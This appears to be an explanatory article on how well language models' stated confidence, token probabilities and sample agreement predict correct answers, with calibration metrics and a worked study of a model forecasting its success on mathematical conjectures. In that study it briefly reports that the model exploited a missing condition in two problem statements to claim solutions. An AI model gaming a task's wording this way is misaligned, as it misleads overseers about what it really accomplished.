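# Stated confidence, token probability and sample agreement as measures of whether a language model's answer is correct

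## What are the three confidence signals, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by writing text, one small piece at a time. Its false answers usually read as smoothly as its true ones. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model gives a definite answer and writes that it is "100% confident" when the user asks, but the answer is wrong. Users would like each answer to come with a number that gives the chance it is correct. Researchers have looked for that number in what the model writes about its own certainty (stated confidence), in the probabilities from which it generates the answer (token probability), and in how often it gives the same answer when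 they repeat the question (sample agreement). None of these is defined as the probability that the answer is correct, though each can be a fair guide to it.

### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

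$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/temperature and rescaling them to sum to one. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens.

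A base model is trained only to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, and can considerably change the model's probabilities.

### One question, four numbers

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. At temperature 1, the model gives the complete reply "Canberra" a probability of 0.50, "Canberra, ACT" 0.15, "It's Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.25. In ten samples, the model answers Canberra eight times, in various wordings, and Sydney twice. When the user asks how sure it is, the model writes "95%".

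| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the string "Canberra" | the product of its token probabilities | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer Canberra | the three wordings added together | 0.75 |
| Sample agreement | eight of ten samples | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence | the model's own reply | 0.95 |

The top two rows are both token scores, which are confidence values computed from the probabilities of an answer's tokens. They differ because a string is only one of the many ways to word an answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer in different words. All the wordings of one answer form an answer class. Reading 0.50 as the model's confidence in Canberra would miss a third of the probability that the model gives to that answer.

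Sample agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. Here it estimates the answer class's probability of 0.75. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since seven or eight of them would be Canberra only a little over half the time. Sample agreement also depends on the sampling settings, even when the model is unchanged. If each reply were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would raise Canberra's share from 0.75 to about 0.82, and greedy decoding would raise it to 1.

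Stated confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes about its own answer. The model generates a figure such as 95% as text, just as it generates the word "Canberra", and only because someone asked for it. It does not calculate the figure from another number such as 0.75. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that the token probability is the only signal that comes with the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they express it. This is a plausible account of where the number comes from, but only a comparison with correct answers can show whether the number is useful.

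### Why a likely answer need not be a true one

All four numbers describe what the model writes, and none is computed by checking facts about Australia. If the two cities were swapped, so that the wordings of Sydney added up to 0.75, eight samples gave Sydney as the answer and the model again wrote "95%", the last three numbers would be the same even though the answer would be false. To learn whether 0.75 or 0.95 can be trusted, we need a record of many such answers, each marked right or wrong.

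The exchange happens in practice wherever people often write something false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that they may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the training text. A model that predicts text better may therefore repeat it more often. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worst. The questions were deliberately hard, and more than half had passed a filter that removed those GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% does not show how truthful models are in general.

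Lin and colleagues measured only whether answers were true, but a misconception could also raise all three confidence signals at once. If most sentences about knuckle-cracking in the training text link it to arthritis, the model assigns most of the probability to wordings of that answer. Samples come from the same distribution, so most of them repeat it. People who pass on the belief also tend not to hedge, which gives the model confident phrasing to imitate.

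Later work on newer models supports parts of this account. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about fictional entities and mixed false answers into the training data. Confident errors increased faster when the false answers agreed with one another than when they varied. On real trivia questions, they counted the wrong answers whose confidence exceeded the average for correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 26% of errors exceeded that threshold by token probability, 20% by agreement, and 62% or 69% by stated confidence, depending on the prompt. Each signal was counted separately, so these figures don't show how many errors scored high on all three. Averaging token probability, agreement and the model's own true-or-false verdict still left 17% of errors above that threshold.

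In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy output and in 15 further samples. Across nine models of up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while unanimous errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

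Misconceptions cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then placed them in a slightly different prompt, such as one written in the voice of a child with a school project. The model then answered some of them wrong. In the main comparisons, between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the threshold that best separated confident from unconfident answers, whether confidence was measured by token probability or by disagreement among samples. The model gave these false answers high confidence even though it could produce the true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none, so cleaner text would not remove the gap between what is likely and what is true.

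### Calibration

A signal may still be worth reading if its values match how often the answers are right. This is calibration. Among answers given with confidence *c*, a fraction *c* should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value *c* that the signal takes. If a model writes "95%" beside two hundred answers, calibration requires about 190 of them to be right. If 120 are right, the model is overconfident at that level, and if 198 are right it is underconfident.

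The definition doesn't apply to a single answer. The invented reply was correct, since Canberra is the capital, but that one success no more confirms the 95% than one dry day confirms a forecast of a 5% chance of rain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accordingly treat calibration as a property of a population of predictions. More exactly, it is a property of the combination of a signal, a set of questions and a correctness rule (the procedure that marks an answer right or wrong), and changing any of the three can change whether the signal counts as calibrated.

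Two signals can give very different values for the same answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got only 16% to 29% right on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probability on the same questions. A signal's value also depends on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and computed their token scores after different prompts. The scores averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The claim that "token probability is overconfident" is therefore incomplete without the text that came before the answer. Kim and Kang also require the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to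 refer to the same answer, a rule that is easy to break by scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own.

How far agreement exceeds accuracy can depend on the set of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. On graduate-level science questions with four options, agreement averaged 0.89, while the most common answer was right 48% of the time. On competition mathematics, the figures were 0.46 and 17%. Students collected the samples using their own prompts and did not log the exact model version, but a small repeat with a logged version found the same figures on the science questions. Ding treats agreement as a score to be tested and does not claim it is a probability.

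Pooling questions can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question, and is right on 90% of an easy set and 50% of a hard set of equal size. It is perfectly calibrated over the two sets together, but underconfident by 20 percentage points on the easy set and overconfident by 20 on the hard set.

The rule for marking answers correct often affects measured calibration. Under exact match with the reference answer "Canberra", the reply "Canberra, ACT" counts as wrong, and a justified 95% looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found this problem on 100 trivia questions, where automatic matching had marked "Hazell" wrong because it differed from "James Hazell". After they checked the answers marked wrong by hand and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose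 from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other, and measured calibration improved. The sample contained so few true errors that a handful of bad labels was enough to make the models look overconfident. The study is small, however, and because it checked only the answers marked wrong, the corrections could hardly have lowered accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. But it doesn't help someone who has time to check only ten answers out of a hundred choose which ten to check.

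That person needs discrimination, which is how well a signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. A signal can have this without being calibrated. If it gave 0.3 to every correct answer and 0.2 to every wrong one, its scores would be poor estimates of the probability of being correct, but a cut-off at 0.25 would separate the answers perfectly. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as subtracting 0.1 from every score, doesn't change discrimination but generally spoils calibration.

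Real signals fall between these extremes. In Meyer and colleagues' sample, which covered DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one roughly 95% of the time, with ties counted as half. Stated confidence can therefore help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, at least on easy trivia, though the figure is rough because each model made only eight or nine errors. Discrimination, like calibration, depends on the conditions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that, with the same model weights, a higher answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was switched off and with errors when it was switched on.

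### Confidence in an answer and a forecast of success

A confidence score can estimate the chance that a particular answer is correct or the chance that the model will get the question right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) calls the first P(True) and the second P(IK), for "I know". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether that answer is correct. The model estimates P(IK) before any answer is proposed, and the target is the fraction of its answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct.

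In the invented example, three quarters of the model's replies to the question are correct, so the ideal forecast of success, made before the model answers, is 0.75. After it answers, the ideal confidence is 1 if the answer is Canberra and 0 if it is Sydney. A system that reused the forecast as its confidence would assign 0.75 to both answers. Over many questions, such a number could be well calibrated and might separate easy questions from hard ones, but it could not separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Similarly, an estimate made before a model starts a programming task describes its chance of completing the task, and the finished program needs a separate assessment.

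## How is calibration tested, and what does a test result show?

A calibration test compares the confidence value for each answer with whether the answer was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures need only these two inputs, which most benchmarks already supply. But developers seldom publish the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

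A tester first has to fix the questions, the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the correctness rule and the signal. A tester who settles any of these choices after seeing the scores can pick the combination that gives the best scores. The tester then marks every answer right or wrong before drawing a diagram and computing scores.

### A worked example

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked it to list 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability of success for each. These probabilities are forecasts, but their calibration is calculated in the same way as for confidence in a finished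 answer.

The model gave its forecasts on August 12, 2026. Until September 1, instances of the same model family worked on the problems with literature search, computation and parallel reviewers. A success was a complete proof or counterexample that passed Lean, a program that checks proofs. A second check compared the formal statement with the original conjecture. Lean's library lacks parts of the field, so some proofs assume geometric facts.

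Khaitan and colleagues then removed 13 problems: eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three did not pose a clear true-or-false question, and in two the model had exploited the omission of a condition from the written statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. Other researchers resolved three of the rest after the forecast date, so a failure means only that this model had not solved the problem by the end of the campaign.

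| Forecast band | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50–.59 | 42 | .525 | 2 | .048 | .477 |
| .60–.69 | 19 | .621 | 1 | .053 | .568 |
| .70–.79 | 17 | .724 | 3 | .176 | .548 |
| .80–.89 | 8 | .825 | 3 | .375 | .450 |
| .90–.99 | 1 | .900 | 0 | .000 | .900 |

### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots each band as a point, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All five points here lie far below it, so the model was overconfident in every band. The first four points rise from left to right, which suggests that the model succeeded more often when its confidence was higher. The fifth drops to zero, but it represents a single conjecture. A diagram that omits the counts gives that point the same weight as the first,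 which represents 42.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $N$ is the total, $\bar p_b$ is the mean confidence in the bin and $\bar y_b$ is its accuracy. For the conjectures:

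$$\frac{42(.477) + 19(.568) + 17(.548) + 8(.450) + 1(.900)}{87} \approx .513$$

The forecasts were on average 51 percentage points too high. Added together, they implied that the model would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because its formula takes absolute values, so a very underconfident model could also have an ECE of .513. ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A forecaster who gave every conjecture a probability of .103, the overall success rate, would have had an ECE of zero, the best possible score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can also produce a low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 96% of the time and always states 100% confidence has an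 ECE of .04.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect. If an answer has a true probability *q* of being correct and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

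$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because the constant forecast of .103 also reaches its minimum.

The same identity splits the score into three parts, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out step by step. Suppose that all the forecasts in a bin equal $p_b$, and that a share $q_b$ of its answers are correct. The bin then contributes $(p_b-q_b)^2 + q_b(1-q_b)$. The second term is the variance of the outcomes inside the bin. Averaged over bins, it equals the variance of all the outcomes minus the variance of the bin accuracies around the overall accuracy $\bar y$. With $w_b$ for the share of answers in each bin,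 this gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(p_b-q_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b w_b(q_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the confidence scores separate answers into groups with different accuracies, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right.

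For the conjectures, reliability is about .267, resolution .010 and uncertainty .093. They combine to about .350, against a reported Brier score of .351. The difference arises because forecasts within a band vary. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that the three-part split is exact only if every forecast in a band has the same value. Otherwise it needs two more terms, one for the spread of the forecasts within bands and one for how that spread relates to the outcomes. These terms are tiny here because the bands are narrow. In the paper's example, forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three parts together exceeded the true Brier score of .19 by up to 25% when the bands were few and wide.

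The model's score of .351 is worse than the .25 it would have scored by forecasting .5 on every problem. Always forecasting the base rate of .103 would have scored .093, since reliability and resolution would both be zero, but nobody knew that rate in advance. Miscalibration added .267 to the model's score, and resolution, its ability to distinguish between problems, subtracted .010. Nearly all of the .267 comes from overall overconfidence, because the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by .513, and the square of that gap is .264.

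The resolution of .010 is also inflated by chance. Even if the bands were unrelated to the outcomes, chance differences between the five bands would produce a resolution of about .004 in a sample of this size. A report on so few successes should include sampling variances for all three parts of the Brier score, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives approximate ones.

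Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare because uncertainty is part of the total. A score of .15 would be good on questions that a model gets right half the time, where always forecasting the base rate scores .25. On the conjectures, .15 would be worse than always forecasting their base rate.

### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

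$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

Nine successes and 78 failures make 702 pairs. The bands alone give an approximate value, with a tie counted as half a pair. Each of the three successes in the .80–.89 band outranks the 72 failures in lower bands and ties with the five in its own, so it scores 74.5 pairs. Each success in the .70–.79 band scores 65, the one in the .60–.69 band scores 49, and each in the lowest band scores 20. The total is 507.5 pairs out of 702, or .72. Khaitan and colleagues obtained .714 from the exact forecasts.

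The ranking therefore carried information, on this estimate, while the probabilities were far too high. AUROC cannot reveal the second fact because it ignores the level of the scores. If someone had subtracted .5 from every forecast, AUROC would still be .714, while ECE would fall from .513 to about .04. (Only a person who already knew the results could have chosen .5.)

A score can also have a high AUROC because it reflects how difficult each question is, even if it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer varied evenly from 0 to 1, with ten answers to each. They gave all ten answers the same score, which was the chance of success on that question. This score had an ECE of .01, a Brier score of .17 and an AUROC of .83. It would be useless for choosing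 among ten answers to one question but very useful for deciding which questions to pass to a human expert, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling such a score uninformative in practice.

### The risk-coverage curve

Someone who acts only on confident answers wants to know how many errors will remain among them. For any threshold, coverage is the share of answers at or above it, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve shows how the two change as the threshold moves. The published forecasts give these points for the conjectures:

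| Keep forecasts of at least | Problems kept | Coverage | Solved | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .85 | 5 | 6% | 2 | .60 |
| .80 | 9 | 10% | 3 | .67 |
| .75 | 17 | 20% | 4 | .76 |
| .70 | 26 | 30% | 6 | .77 |
| .60 | 45 | 52% | 7 | .84 |
| .50 | 87 | 100% | 9 | .90 |

A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of at least .75 would have succeeded on 23.5% of them, compared with 7.1% of the other 70. At no threshold did the model solve most of the selected problems, and it did not solve the only problem with a forecast above .85. Ranking the problems by forecast could help a mathematician choose where to start, but could not identify problems that the model would reliably solve.

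The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by ordering the answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the first *i* answers for every *i*, and averaging:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

This area depends heavily on overall accuracy. With nine successes in 87, even a perfect ranking would have an area of about .67, because any selection of more than nine answers includes failures. For this reason, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how far the area exceeds that of a perfect ranking.

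Both versions average over thresholds that perhaps nobody intends to use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore also gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* chooses a threshold to meet a target error rate, then measures how far the error rate on test answers differs from that target. ECE cannot replace either check, because a small average gap over all answers may hide a large one among the few above the threshold.

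### How much the conjecture study can establish

The evidence for overconfidence is strong. The 95% interval for the success rate is .055 to .185, far below the mean forecast of .617. Even the results in the most successful band would be unlikely if its forecasts were accurate. If eight independent problems each had a .825 chance of success, three or fewer successes would occur about 0.6% of the time.

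The evidence for a useful ranking is much weaker, because it rests on nine successes that were not independent. One compactness argument solved two linked problems and another line of reasoning solved three more, so five of the nine successes came from two groups of related conjectures. To allow for this, Khaitan and colleagues grouped related problems and resampled whole groups, using the 92 problems that were open at the forecast date. The 95% interval for AUROC was .407 to .906, which includes the chance level of .5. The same problem arises in ordinary benchmarks when several questions share a passage or template, and treating those questions as independent makes the interval too narrow.

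The study also does not record how much work the model put into each conjecture. If the model tried harder on those it had rated highly, the extra effort could have produced some of the ranking. Khaitan and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish a saving in computing effort for this reason.

The model also chose the problems, and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher. Selecting problems this way doesn't make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because calibration has to hold at each forecast level separately. But it leaves forecasts below 50% untested, so the study can't show how often this model's 10% forecasts would come true. It also can't show how the model would rate problems that a mathematician brought to it.

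### Too few answers, and the choice of bins

If the true accuracy in a bin is *q* and the bin holds *n* independent answers, the observed accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a true accuracy of .8, the standard error is .126 with ten answers, .04 with 100 and .01 with 1,600. The observed rate of .375 for the eight conjectures in the .80–.89 band has a standard error of about .17. To estimate an accuracy near .8 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 250 answers in that bin.

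Taking more samples from the same questions improves the estimate of how often the model succeeds on each one, but it doesn't replace testing more questions. A test with 100 samples from each of 20 questions still covers only 20 questions. The error in each question's estimate again shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 samples per question to make these estimates.

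Sampling error also pushes ECE upwards. Chance gaps above and below the diagonal do not cancel, because ECE takes their absolute values. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 100 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE would average about .10. With 10,000 answers, it would average about .01. An ECE of .08 on a small test set may therefore be no evidence of miscalibration, and the ECEs of two models with different numbers of answers cannot be compared without a correction.

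Using fewer bins reduces this noise but creates another error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that overconfident and underconfident answers can offset one another inside a wide bin. With a single bin, ECE is the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy. The number of bins makes almost no difference for the conjectures, because the errors in every band were in the same direction, but it can determine the result for a model with smaller errors in both directions.

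Researchers have several ways to reduce the errors that binning introduces. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias of the binned estimate shrinks when there are few bins relative to answers, and proposes an estimator based on ranks. Smoothed estimators replace the bins with a weighted average over answers of similar confidence. This avoids abrupt bin edges, but researchers still have to choose how wide the average should be, and a wide one averages out opposite errors just as a wide bin does. Stephenson and colleagues describe binning as a crude form of smoothing, which reduces noise but adds bias.

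### Tied scores

Models tend to state a few round numbers, and Dai and Wang (2026) warn in *Beyond 0–100* that this leaves many bins sparse or empty. Ties also affect ranking measures. AUROC gives only half credit for each tied pair, and a signal with few distinct values cannot rank the answers that share a value. The formula for AURC assumes no ties. When forty answers share a confidence of .95, their order is arbitrary, and an order that happens to put the correct ones first lowers the area. A user also cannot use the score to pick the top 20 of those forty. A test should therefore plot only the thresholds that the signal's distinct values allow, as in the table above, or average over random orders of the tied answers.

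### Wrong labels

Every measure so far assumes that the correctness labels are right. The conjecture study shows how much a few labels can change a result. Of the 92 problems open at the forecast date, the model answered 11 as written, including the two whose statements lacked a condition. With the same forecasts, Khaitan and colleagues found an AUROC of .660 when they counted those two as successes and .718 when they counted them as failures.

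Researchers rarely check the correctness labels in large test sets against human judgment. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automated judge to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those checked the judge against human labels. The judges included other language models, exact matching and measures of word overlap.

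The choice of judge can greatly change measured accuracy. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions correct and left 36.5% ambiguous, while a language model marked 54.6% of the same answers correct. A signal with a mean confidence of .55 would match overall accuracy as judged by the language model but exceed it by 29 percentage points under the word-overlap rule. AUROC for the signal the paper tested changed much less, from .571 to .599. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) observes that a language model's verdicts can change with the prompt, the model family or the run, so repeating a test with the same kind of judge may also give a different result.

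How label errors affect AUROC depends on whether they are related to the signal. Random errors move AUROC towards .5. If half the answers are correct and a judge flips 10% of the labels at random, a perfect signal drops from 1.00 to .90 and a signal at .70 drops to .66, while an uninformative one stays at .50. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) concludes that random errors leave AUROC noisy but unbiased, which can be true of the order of two signals but not of their values. The larger drop for better signals may partly explain why Ilia and Aziz found that bad judges usually harmed the best signals most, though they also trace the harm to the kinds of error each judge makes.

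A judge's errors are more dangerous when they correlate with the confidence signal, because they can make one signal look better than another. Answer length often causes this. Longer answers usually have lower probability, since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the judge also tends to mark long answers wrong, low probability will appear to predict errors even where the long answers are right. A larger test set makes the result more precise but does not remove this bias. To address it, people can label a sample of both high-confidence and low-confidence answers and compare the judge's mistakes across the two groups.

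### Errors that cancel between groups

Pooling different kinds of question can hide opposite errors, even when the labels are accurate and the sample is large. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations in functional analysis.

A stricter test requires calibration within each group. For a confidence *c* and a group *g*, it asks whether

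$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{group} = g) = c$$

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) applies this condition to groups of similar questions and answers. Multicalibration extends it to a collection of groups that may overlap, so one answer can count under both "medicine" and "long questions".

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found that overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out even within a single topic. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. A separate predictor, already adjusted to be calibrated on every topic, estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. For answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80%, the predictor seemed accurate, with a mean confidence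 of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it did not. Mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

This is one cell of one diagram, chosen to illustrate the problem, but the pattern also appeared elsewhere. When Fedorova and colleagues also grouped answers by features of the reasoning, such as whether it revised an earlier claim, the Brier score on new answers across four benchmarks was 4.5% to 15.0% lower than with adjustment by topic alone.

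There is no natural limit to how many groups testers could check, but each division leaves fewer answers per bin. Testing ten topics, with ten confidence bins each and 250 answers per bin, takes 25,000 labelled answers. Testers can therefore check only some groups, and should choose them before seeing the results. They should prioritise the topics people will use the model for and the groups where an undetected error would do the most harm. A model that passes on those groups may still be poorly calibrated on others.

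### Whether confidence survives rewording

The usual measures of calibration don't test whether confidence changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Xia and colleagues tested this for ten ways of computing confidence, using four sets of factual questions and 11 models, mostly released in 2024. They examined whether each method was robust, stable and sensitive. A robust method gives the same value when someone rewords the prompt and the model gives an equivalent answer. A stable method gives the same value to different wordings of one answer. A sensitive method gives different values to answers with different meanings.

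To measure robustness, they wrote ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and calculated how much the confidence varied. For stability and sensitivity, they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-4o to group those with the same meaning. The scores for robustness and stability are 1 minus the average standard deviation, so .94 means that confidence typically varied by .06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity score is the difference in confidence between the most common group of answers and the rarest, minus the difference among wordings within the most common group.

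Most methods were robust and stable but not sensitive. The averages over all models on SciQ, a set of science questions, are typical:

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | .94 | .92 | .17 |
| P(True) | .95 | .97 | .18 |
| Stated confidence | .99 | 1.00 | .03 |
| P(IK), read from the question alone | .98 | 1.00 | .00 |

P(IK) is computed without the answer, so its perfect stability and zero sensitivity follow from its design. Stated confidence came close to the same result even though the model had received the answer. A high stability score alone therefore does not show that a method is good, since a method that returned .95 for everything would also achieve one.

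The robustness results hold only for small changes of instruction. In Kim and Kang's study, token scores shifted far more between a bare question and a full prompt. The sensitivity measure is also limited because it counts any change in confidence, including one in the wrong direction. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, a score randomly set to 0 or 1 had a sensitivity of .18, the same as P(True) on the science questions, though the random score's stability was only .72. Sensitivity is therefore meaningful only alongside stability, and only AUROC or a similar measure can show whether correct answers get higher values. Sensitivity and AUROC are not interchangeable, since their rank correlation across methods and models was only .26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

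Xia and colleagues left out sample agreement because their measures depend on repeated samples. They note that sample agreement would not automatically have an advantage, since two different answers that each appear in three of ten samples would receive the same confidence.

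## What does the probability of an answer's tokens measure?

A model gives a probability to every token it writes, but a user wants one confidence value for the whole answer. Researchers combine the token probabilities in several ways, which can give very different values for the same answer. All of these values measure how likely the model was to write particular words. Another token score, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

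### The probability of a string

Each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product measures how likely the model is to write those exact tokens, not how likely the answer is to be true. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of .9, .8 and .7, the product is .504, so at temperature 1 the model would write exactly those tokens in about half of its replies to the same prompt.

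The product should include the token that marks the end of the reply. In the invented example about Australia, the model gives the reply "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and the reply "Canberra, ACT" 0.15. If "Canberra" is a single token, the model starts its reply with it 65% of the time and stops there in about 77% of those cases. A tester who leaves out the end token would report 0.65 instead of 0.50 for the complete reply "Canberra".

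### Length and the choice of score

Each extra token below probability 1 lowers the product. Twenty tokens at .95 each have a product of only .36, even though the model was close to certain at every step. Shorinwa and colleagues note that a long answer can therefore score lower than a short one with the same meaning. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

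$$g = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

For the three tokens above, *g* is .796. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is 1/*g*, or 1.26 here.) If each token had a probability of .796, the product would still be .504, but no event in this example has that probability. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* calls length normalisation an ad hoc solution.

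Testers can also use only the first token or the least probable one. The four scores can rank the same answers differently, as three invented examples show:

| Token probabilities | First token | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9, .8, .7 | .90 | .504 | .796 | .70 |
| .3, .99, .99, .99 | .30 | .291 | .735 | .30 |
| nine at .99, then .2 | .99 | .183 | .844 | .20 |

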